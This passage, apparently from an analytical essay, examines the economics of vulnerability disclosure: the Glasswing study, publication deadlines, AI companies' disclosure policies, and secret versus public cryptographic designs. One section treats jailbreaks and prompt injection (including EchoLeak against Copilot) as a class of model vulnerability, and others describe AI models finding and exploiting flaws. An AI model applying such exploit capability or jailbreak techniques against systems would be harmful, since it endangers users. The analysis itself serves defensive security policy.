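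AI may push all of these rates up. If many people run similar models over the same code, which takes little skill, they will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities. The table includes 50% for this reason, although no one has measured such a rate. A rate that high would strengthen the case for looking first, because an attacker's model may soon find the same vulnerabilities.

### What happened when 13 companies got a better search tool

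In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities with little human help. The first twelve were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. IBM joined in May. Participants could use the model to search their own and open-source software, while most other companies and all independent researchers had only weaker models.

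In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk compared the change in these 13 organisations' disclosures with the change at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. This comparison is closer to an experiment than anything in the older debate. In the six months after the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra vulnerabilities a month for an average firm that had been publishing 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities grew even faster, to about two and a half times their earlier level.

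The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a vulnerability's identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have raised it. At the average firm, vulnerabilities credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. When Mosk tested a launch date one year earlier than the real one, the effect disappeared, as it should if the launch caused it.

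Mythos's share of the growth is less certain. Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the public in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use that one either. When Mosk accounted for its release, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120% to about 63%. Reports to the Glasswing firms from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, also roughly tripled. Something else, perhaps the publicly available models, was probably also raising the number of flaws found.

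Mosk's second comparison group was 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Relative to this group, the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew by only about 40%. But this comparison has to stop in May 2026, because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June and some of the 26 may have been among them. It therefore leaves out the later months, when the Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was mostly larger.

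More disclosures help only if attackers would otherwise have exploited the vulnerabilities the firms found. Mosk used two catalogues of known attacks to check which vulnerabilities attackers had exploited, and when. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The share that attackers exploited within a month, which started at 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

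The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall just because companies publish more of them. The lower share therefore doesn't by itself show that the companies are now beating attackers to the vulnerabilities, although the paper's summary comes close to that conclusion. Before the launch, 13 firms each published 29 vulnerabilities a month, about 380 in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these within three months, or 1.7%. If the total rises by two thirds, to about 630, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0%.

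That is roughly what happened, since the number of exploited vulnerabilities stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk accepts that the lower share reflects dilution and says this is almost automatic. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a model can find a vulnerability by reading code. Adding thousands of vulnerabilities found by models must therefore reduce the share found through attacks.

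The search may still have prevented some attacks, even though the count did not change. Mosk estimates that vulnerabilities exploited within three months fell by about a third after the launch relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but the uncertainty runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40%. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so a large improvement could easily go unnoticed in half a year. Before the launch, attackers had also already prepared much of what they used in those six months. If finding vulnerabilities early does keep them from attackers, the effect should appear later, as those supplies run down.

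One result does weigh against Rescorla. These firms published far more vulnerabilities than before, and publication is supposed to produce attacks, but Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the extra ones. The extra vulnerabilities were usable, since public exploit code for the firms' vulnerabilities grew in step with disclosures, by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. A standard scoring system also rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Perhaps attackers have limited time and already had enough to work with. Rescorla's A, the harm from an extra disclosure, was small, at least in the first three months.

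The search also affected companies that did not take part. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Part of the drop may continue a shift that began before the launch. But if researchers move to other vendors' code when a vendor starts searching its own code well, that vendor's search indirectly helps products it never examined.

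The disclosures are also only part of what the model found. According to Anthropic, its partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. They had not yet published most of these, and the extra disclosures Mosk measured came to about 470 a month. Mosk saw no slowdown in fixes, but could measure this only for vulnerabilities that had been both fixed and disclosed. An attacker with a comparable model can still find the rest until vendors fix them, whereas attackers had no such model during the race Mosk describes.

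### From bugs in code to weaknesses in models

All of this evidence concerns ordinary software, so it applies directly to ordinary software flaws in AI systems, such as Ray's missing login check or Cline's failure to delete credentials. Whether it applies to jailbreaks and prompt injection is uncertain, because those come from what a model has learned rather than from any single line of code.

The first difficulty is deciding whether two findings are the same vulnerability. Suppose two people use differently worded requests to get the same dangerous instructions from a chatbot. The second person has rediscovered the first person's vulnerability only if both requests count as one. Ozment and Schechter faced a mild version of this problem and treated closely related reports from the same few days as one. In code, it helps to ask whether a single fix closes both holes. This test is less helpful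 for a model, because a developer can retrain it so that both requests fail but can't easily tell which other wordings now fail too.

The rediscovery rate r therefore depends on how broadly one describes the vulnerability. Perhaps nobody but Aim would have found EchoLeak's exact path through Copilot, so r for that path may be close to zero. But the general weakness was already familiar from other products, which puts r close to one.

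Rescorla also considered what would follow if the supply of vulnerabilities were effectively infinite. The chance of someone else finding any particular one would approach zero, so reporting it would do only harm. The possible inputs to a language model are practically endless, so a developer who blocks jailbreaks one wording at a time may be in that position. But Rescorla thought it more realistic that some vulnerabilities are obvious enough for several people to find, while the rest are so numerous that finding some hardly reduces the number left. If models are like that, finding the obvious jailbreaks first is worthwhile, because attackers would find them too. Searching for ever stranger ones protects users only if the results let the developer remove a whole type of weakness at once.

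OpenBSD also improved because most of its code stayed the same. When Ozment and Schechter's study ended, at least 61% of the code had not changed in seven and a half years, so a vulnerability, once removed, usually stayed removed. AI companies replace their models much faster. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus between February and May 2026. A new model may keep the old one's weaknesses, lose them or gain others, and unlike OpenBSD's developers, its makers can't compare two versions line by line to find out.

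An AI model that a company runs on its own servers can be easier to protect than the software Rescorla had in mind. If the company can fix a flaw quietly, reporting it privately leads to almost no harm from attacks, so the report is worthwhile even if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. Nobody can recall the released copies of an open-weight model, so the harm from disclosing a flaw stays high for as long as anyone uses them. The best time to look for flaws in such a model is therefore before its release.

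## Does a publication deadline speed up fixes or help attackers?

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who reports a vulnerability to the vendor usually sets a deadline for publishing it, often 90 days after the report. A longer deadline gives attackers more time to find the vulnerability independently, while a shorter one makes it more likely that publication comes before users have installed a fix, leaving them at risk from anyone who reads it. If vendors worked at the same speed whatever the deadline, choosing its length would only mean balancing these two risks, but the argument for short deadlines is that they make vendors work faster.

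### Why a vendor left alone fixes late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat disclosure as a decision in two steps. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, sets the disclosure window, and the vendor then chooses when to release its fix. A faster fix costs the vendor more, for instance because it has to take programmers off other work. A slower fix costs users more, because attackers have longer to harm them. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, for example when customers leave. If the fix comes out after t days, a simple version of the costs is

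vendor's cost = C(t) + λ × L(t)

society's cost = C(t) + L(t)

where C is the cost of making the fix, L is the users' losses, and λ is the share of those losses that the vendor bears, between 0 and 1. Each extra day of waiting reduces C and increases L. Society does best if the vendor stops waiting when a day's saving no longer covers the users' extra losses. The vendor keeps waiting until the saving no longer covers its own share of them, which happens later.

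This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a deadline. Suppose a fix that takes t days costs $1.6 million divided by t, so a 40-day fix costs $40,000 and an 80-day fix costs $20,000. Because an attacker might find the vulnerability while it is private, users lose an average of $1,000 a day during that time. Their losses rise to $16,000 a day once it is public. The losses stop when the fix comes out, and the vendor bears a quarter of them.

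| Deadline for publication | Vendor releases fix | Cost of fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 80 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Day 40 | Day 40 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Day 20 | Day 20 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 20 | $80,000 | $170,000 | $250,000 |
| Day 0 (full disclosure) | Day 20 | $80,000 | $320,000 | $400,000 |

With a 40-day deadline, the vendor finishes on day 40, because another day would save it $1,000 but cost it $4,000, a quarter of $16,000. Day 40 is also the best date for society. But the vendor gains nothing by finishing before day 20, so an earlier deadline than that only adds to the users' losses.

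The full economic model gives similar results. The vendor typically releases its fix later than is best for society, so the planner should shorten the window to hurry the vendor, sometimes until the fix and the publication come out at the same time. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer window does not always produce a better fix. A deadline has little effect on a vendor with λ near zero, such as the maker of an abandoned product, because the vendor loses almost nothing when attackers hurt its users.

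### Vendors under a deadline

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether real vendors respond to publication. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerabilities, to estimate a vendor's chance of releasing a fix at any given moment, before and after disclosure. Disclosure multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a 1% chance each day, that would cut the expected wait from 100 days to about 40.

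People choose when to publish, so the comparison is not an experiment. For example, someone may publish because attacks have begun, and the attacks would hurry the vendor anyway. The study also measures the effect of publication itself, when users are already at greater risk. Ideally, the threat of publication would get the vendor to fix the flaw before the deadline.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, has the best-known record of setting publication deadlines. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publication, plus 14 more if they expect to finish within that time. Schoen (2022) reports that the team sent vendors 376 vulnerabilities under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, and that vendors had fixed 351 by February 2022. Of the 346 fixes with detailed timings, vendors finished 294 by day 90 and another 34 in the extra two weeks. The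 average fix took 61 days, falling from 67 days for vulnerabilities reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021.

These timings leave out vulnerabilities that vendors never fixed. Vendors met the 90-day deadline for 78% of all 376 reports. That is well below the 97.7% that Security Magazine quotes from Project Zero's announcement of its 2020 policy, though the two figures cover different periods and may treat the extra two weeks differently.

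Most vendors can fix a serious vulnerability in about two months, but Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline, so its data can't show how much the deadline speeds up fixes. Schoen suspects that vendors handle Project Zero's reports unusually fast, partly because they know the team will publish and partly because they trust its findings.

The Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, offers a rough comparison because it has a 120-day deadline. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 of its advisories in *SoK*, a survey of AI's effect on vulnerability research. Among cases with a fix, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors given more time therefore took longer, and typically finished shortly before the deadline, much as in the economic model. But the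 two programmes report different vulnerabilities to different vendors, so the deadline may explain only part of the gap.

The Zero Day Initiative's figures stayed stable even though the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Vendors may have kept up with the extra work, or more reports may be waiting without a fix, since the median includes only fixed cases. The latest quarter's median of 148 days was the highest in the series, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixes.

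Google's median time to fix Chrome bugs reported by outsiders fell from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues do not establish why these fixes were faster. AI-found bugs may be easier to fix, or the reports may come with better explanations.

### Between the fix and the user

Users are not safe until they receive and install a fix, a delay that the worked example leaves out. Attackers can also use the fix to work out what was wrong. This matters especially for open-source software, where a fix often appears in the public code before it reaches users. Schoen found that Chrome took an average of 5 days to put a fix in its public code and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, the averages were 12 days and 61 days. An attacker who watched WebKit's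 code therefore had about two months, on average, to use a vulnerability before Apple released the fix.

AI makes delays in installing fixes more dangerous. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Claude Mythos Preview produced working browser exploits within hours of seeing a public fix. They also cite evidence that a fix for software on company employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

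Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they meet that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the team finds attackers already using the vulnerability, vendors get 7 days instead of 90, because secrecy then mostly keeps the victims uninformed.

The team has also tried publishing some information much earlier. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Companies that build on the product can then prepare for an update. Attackers also learn which product to search, although this helps them little when the product is as large as an operating system.

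### How soon attacks follow publication

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) provides evidence that publication helps attackers. It identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in secret, 15 of which had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study's records before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

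The size of that increase is uncertain because the study counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. More fundamentally, attackers already had a working exploit for every vulnerability in the sample. A vulnerability that only a researcher knows about may attract far less attention when it becomes public. The Glasswing study found that publishing many more vulnerabilities in 2026 did not noticeably increase the number that attackers exploited within three months.

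When attackers do use a published vulnerability, they often start quickly. Lbath and colleagues analysed the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For vulnerabilities listed within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day of publication. Neither figure showed a trend, so AI has not yet noticeably shortened the time to attack.

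Lbath and colleagues also cite estimates from the security company Mandiant that appear to conflict with this. In 2018 and 2019, the first attack Mandiant saw came an average of 63 days after the fix. That average fell to 5 days in 2023, and by 2025 the first attack came about a week before the fix on average. Most of that change happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The 2025 average means that many attacks began before there was a fix, and a researcher's deadline can't have caused an attack that came before publication.

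A missed deadline is dangerous because vendors take months to fix a vulnerability that attackers can exploit in days. If a vendor needs 100 days and the finder publishes on day 30, the vulnerability is public for 70 days before a fix is available. A shorter deadline is worth this risk only if it makes enough vendors finish much sooner.

### The dispute over windows in 2026

Anthropic, which uses its AI models to find vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, is shortening its disclosure deadline on the assumption that vendors can finish fixes sooner. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and to 45 for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a fix instead of 45, and will contact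 an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied after 15 days instead of 30.

Anthropic gives two reasons. AI models can help write fixes, and when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Both reasons fit the economic model. In the worked example, the best deadline would fall from 40 days to 20 if a higher risk of rediscovery raised users' losses before publication from $1,000 to $4,000 a day, or if AI cut the cost of fixes to a quarter.

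The evidence for these two changes is uneven. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but does not publish a rate. Chrome's quick repairs of AI-found bugs show that a large company can meet a 30-day deadline. The Zero Day Initiative's figures suggest that most of the vendors it deals with would have to fix bugs several times faster to meet it. Anthropic does allow more time for critical infrastructure and for vulnerabilities that require changes to a technical standard.

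Anthropic has also enforced its deadline leniently. It acknowledges that it has not published some high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that are past its existing 90-day deadline, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. The extension is kind to maintainers, but a deadline speeds up fixes only when vendors expect the finder to keep to it.

OpenAI made a similar forecast but reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, although the company may publish when it considers this in the public interest. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. It focused on how much time maintainers need, whereas Anthropic's newer policy gives more weight to how much time attackers need.

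*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI has since proposed for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the bug and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, then get an early warning, followed by governments and then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the fix is public, the responders help people install it. Maintainers have the final say on who hears early, and each participant gets only the information it needs.

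The plan grew out of a two-month response to two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one using an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. In what appears to be the same case, Lbath and colleagues report that three parties found one PHP vulnerability within six weeks, and that attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The case supports Anthropic's concern about rediscovery. It also shows a risk in OpenAI's plan, because any organisation that gets an early warning could leak it. If 50 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

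Some maintainers of open-source software doubt that handling vulnerability reports in private still works. Stanley (2026) coordinates such reports for large projects with a 90-day limit on secrecy. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he writes that "our processes are bursting at the seams" and that handling so many reports in private has led to more accidental leaks. Developers also paste secret reports into public AI services for help. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help with the fixes.

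Stanley's colleagues replied that some AI companies promise business customers not to train models on their inputs. Even if a service did learn from a secret report, they said, the information would take about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than the secrecy lasts. They also argued that AI searches are slow and expensive, so one person finding a bug with a model does not mean that anyone else easily could. This last argument is weakening because AI is quickly getting cheaper and open-weight models have followed the best private ones within months.

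Stanley continued to advise colleagues to use secrecy only when necessary, but he did not abandon it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) points to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several servers for the internet's address system who seem to share his doubts. The Linux maintainers have gone further. According to Lbath and colleagues, they now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

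That rule makes sense for a bug that anyone with a cheap model could find, since the bug is hardly secret. It is riskier for a bug that only an unreleased model can find, because immediate publication would reveal it to attackers who could not yet find it with their own tools. Before deciding whether to follow the rule, a maintainer would need to know which model found the bug, and preferably whether weaker models also find it.

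### More reports than anyone can fix

A deadline can persuade a vendor to move programmers from other work, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time. Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found vulnerabilities shows how large the backlog has become. In the November 2026 figures that Lbath and colleagues use, maintainers had fixed 464 (25%) of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed, and 165 (5%) of another 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. In total, they had fixed 629 of 5,087. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among about as many reports. The counts may differ because VulnCheck used a different date or a stricter definition of a fix.

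These percentages will rise as maintainers work through recent reports, and some of the reports may be wrong. The problem also predates AI. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux developers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated bug finder, within 90 days. By contrast, vendors had fixed 94% of the 87 reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder, by October 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a programme selects which reports to send or sends them in bulk, but warn that the programmes' reports also differ in severity and validity.

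When maintainers are overloaded, the length of the disclosure window matters less than the number of reports. Suppose a project receives 50 valid reports a month and can fix 10. Whether the window is 30 days or 90, 40 of each month's reports will eventually reach their deadline without a fix. A longer window only delays their publication. To prevent it, the finder has to send fewer reports or send fixes that maintainers can safely accept.

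Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project, and includes a fix where possible. Its new deadlines also don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. Without these measures, a 30-day deadline could produce a long public list of unfixed vulnerabilities, mostly in software whose maintainers could not have fixed them faster.

### Findings held back altogether

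Sometimes a finder gives no publication date. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and software updates. They had told the US government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to a summary on Digg, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

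Cryptography is one of the hardest cases for an ordinary deadline. Many products from different vendors may use the same cryptographic method, so replacing it can require a new standard and then years of updates. A deadline of 30 or even 90 days would be far too short for a serious weakness in a widely used method. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption, and no later fix protects messages already copied.

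Secrecy has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat unless they see the findings. The government also has a conflict of interest in receiving them, since the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The NSA has kept vulnerabilities for its own use before, as its leaked hacking tools showed.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She points out that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause by two American companies would give defenders less warning without stopping foreign researchers. Withholding the details can still give defenders time, but only if the people who design and replace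 cryptographic methods learn enough to start work.

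## What happened when other technologies kept their security secret?

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the details of particular weaknesses in cryptography. Makers of radios, car locks and voting machines have gone further and kept their designs secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cryptographers have long distrusted this approach. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret value that its users choose and can change.

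The principle is practical because an army that loses a key can choose another the same day, but one that relies on a secret design has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one. A maker can follow the principle without publishing, by assuming that the enemy knows the design but still keeping it private as an extra obstacle, as the NSA does with some of its own ciphers. The case for publishing also depends on outsiders finding weaknesses the maker missed, and finding them before attackers do.

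### Whom secrecy keeps out

Secrecy raises the cost of finding a weakness for researchers as well as attackers. In an invented example, finding a weakness in a radio cipher costs $50,000 if the design is public and $250,000 if the searcher must first extract the design from the hardware. Secrecy would stop a criminal who expects to earn $100,000 by eavesdropping. It would also stop a researcher with a $100,000 grant, the only person in the example who would have reported the weakness. It would not stop the most capable attacker, an intelligence agency that values police conversations at $10 million.

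Secrecy looks better when every likely attacker resembles the criminal. Even then, only the first attacker has to pay the full $250,000, because they can sell the design, or a tool that uses it, to the others.

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that openness could help attackers and defenders equally. In a common model of large programs, after t hours of testing, further weaknesses turn up at a rate of about k/t an hour, where k is a constant. If publishing the design lets everyone search m times faster, testers do the equivalent of mt hours of work before release, which lowers the rate to k/(mt). But attackers also search m times faster, so they find weaknesses at a rate of

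m × k/(mt) = k/t

which is the same as before. On this model, openness improves security only if it attracts more defenders than attackers, or brings the defenders in earlier.

### Three secret designs

TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s that many police and military forces use. It is also used in critical infrastructure in more than 100 countries, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023). The standard is public, but its four encryption algorithms were kept secret. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

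Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, recovered the algorithms by reverse engineering and found five vulnerabilities in 2021. They published their findings only in July and August 2023, a far longer delay than the 90 days common in software. The worst vulnerability was in a cipher called TEA1. TEA1 compresses its 80-bit keys to 32 bits before use, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2022-24402* (2023), an entry in a Spanish government database. A computer that tries 10 million keys a second would need almost four billion years to try every 80-bit key, but only about seven minutes to try every 32-bit key.

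The weakness in TEA1 was probably deliberate. ETSI, the European body responsible for TETRA, denied that there was a backdoor. It said that it had specified the standard with national security agencies, and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that this was "the very definition of a backdoor". Some people in government presumably knew that TEA1 was weak long before most of its users did.

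Nobody has shown that attackers used the TETRA vulnerabilities. A news story that Vulners reposted in July 2023 mentions no conclusive evidence of exploitation. This is only weak evidence that no attacks happened, because someone who records radio traffic and decrypts it at home leaves no trace on the victim's equipment.

Later in 2023, ETSI decided to publish the algorithms. Other parts of TETRA security remained private, and Midnight Blue later found six more flaws, described in iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. The most serious was an intentionally weakened version of the standard cipher AES, with an effective key of 56 bits instead of 128. In 1998, a purpose-built machine had broken a 56-bit key in less than three days.

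The second secret design was Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that controls whether the engine starts. Volkswagen and several other carmakers used it. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands worked out its cipher and found weaknesses. They gave the chip's maker about nine months' notice and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen went to court in England, and in June 2013 the judge granted an interim injunction, which barred them until a trial from publishing the paper with the algorithm in it. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* summarises the ruling. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

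The judge had to weigh academic freedom against the security of millions of cars that Volkswagen could not quickly fix. That concern was reasonable, but the cipher was no longer much of a secret. The researchers had extracted it from a program for copying car keys that had been on sale on the internet since 2009. Somebody had therefore worked out the cipher at least four years before the court protected it, and anyone who bought the program could do the same as the researchers. The injunction mainly delayed the people who wanted to warn car owners. (AI researchers have met legal threats too.)

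The third case is unusual because a government made the companies show their design to outside reviewers. In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned teams led by the University of California to examine voting machines from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The teams read the source code, which the makers treated as a trade secret, and found serious vulnerabilities in all three systems, including ways to alter votes. Laboratories paid by the makers had already tested and passed the machines. Bowen withdrew the state's approval and restored it only with new restrictions.

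The machines' makers and some election officials objected that the reviewers had the source code and ample access, whereas a real attacker would face poll workers, seals and locked rooms. The objection has some merit, because the review established what a well-informed attacker could do to the machines but not how likely an attack was. There is no public evidence that anyone had used these weaknesses to change an election, although an intruder who can alter a machine's records can also hide the intrusion.

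Part of Diebold's code leaked in 2003, and other researchers published an analysis of it that year. Four years later, the California team found that Diebold still had not fixed many of the most serious flaws described in earlier studies.

### Designs that anyone could attack before use

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose a new standard cipher, on condition that they published their designs. It accepted fifteen designs. The contest gave each team a reason to look for weaknesses in the other fourteen, and cryptographers quickly broke several candidates. They attacked one of these, MAGENTA, at the same conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in 2000 and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

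Researchers have kept attacking AES ever since, mostly in weakened forms that show how much safety margin is left. The version with 128-bit keys scrambles its input in ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model made an attack on seven of these rounds 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The key's owner would still have to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, far too many to be practical. AES users can therefore know roughly how close anyone has publicly come to breaking it, information that TEA1 users did not have before 2023.

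NIST began a similar contest in 2016 for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Two prominent candidates failed in 2022. In February, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, in about an hour. Neither scheme had become a standard, so nobody had to replace millions of devices. But Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, so public review still took more than a decade to find these attacks.

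Review became much faster in 2026. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK, another signature scheme, among the nine candidates left after 18 months of evaluation. Mythos Preview then found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, guided by a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of mathematics. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a HAWK key by solving a well-known geometric problem of about half the size that the scheme's security seemed to require.

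The attack cut the work needed to break a small test version of HAWK from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day because the simple repairs would have made it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026). No users were harmed, though the designers lost years of work.

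HAWK's design was public, so an attacker could have run the same search, but there would have been nothing to steal because no product relied on HAWK. Anderson's symmetry does not hold during a contest, when defenders can search at full speed and attackers have no target.

### Public does not always mean examined

Publishing a design allows others to review it but doesn't ensure that anyone will, and reviewers give most of their attention to fashionable designs. LEA, a cipher for small devices, is part of an international standard. Mythos Preview broke 13 of its 24 rounds in less than an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack required about 2^86 steps. The full cipher remains unbroken, but Anthropic expects that many other ciphers in use have been reviewed less than they should be.

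Even heavy scrutiny can miss flaws. Those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 lie in the mathematics and, according to Anthropic (2026), "have always existed". Outsiders could have found them at any time, but for years either nobody did or nobody admitted it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies confirmed some of the affected systems are in use.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that programs use to make their keys, is the awkward case for supporters of openness. The NSA developed it, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006 without holding a contest. It relies on two fixed public values, whose origin the standard did not convincingly explain. In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference that whoever chose these values could have kept a secret number linking them and used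 it to predict the generator's output from a small sample. Nobody could tell from the standard whether anyone had kept such a number.

Outsiders had published an explanation of the problem little more than a year after the standard appeared. The generator stayed in the standard, and the company RSA Security kept it as the default in a widely sold programming toolkit. Many cryptographers assumed nobody would use it, because it was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had planted a weakness in a standard. RSA Security then told its customers to stop using the generator.

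An attacker made use of the design in the meantime. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, had built the generator into its firewalls but replaced one of the standard values with its own. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers traced part of it to 2012, five years after the public warning, when somebody had swapped Juniper's value for another. Whoever made the change could probably decrypt traffic that customers thought was private.

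Like the Ray and Cline cases, this was a failure to act on a report. Openness helped people find the weakness quickly, but vendors and the standards body had little reason to respond until the story became a scandal.

### Is the comparison fair to secrecy?

The cases differ most in how many people already depended on a design when outsiders published its weakness.

| Technology | Design | Stage at which outsiders published | Did anyone else know first? |
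|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA's TEA1 cipher | Secret | In use for decades | Probably some government agencies |
| Megamos Crypto | Secret | In millions of cars | Makers of a key-copying tool knew the cipher |
| California's voting machines | Secret code | In use in elections | No public evidence |
| Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK | Public contest | Before becoming standards | No public evidence |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Public, without a contest | About a year after becoming a standard | Possibly its designers |

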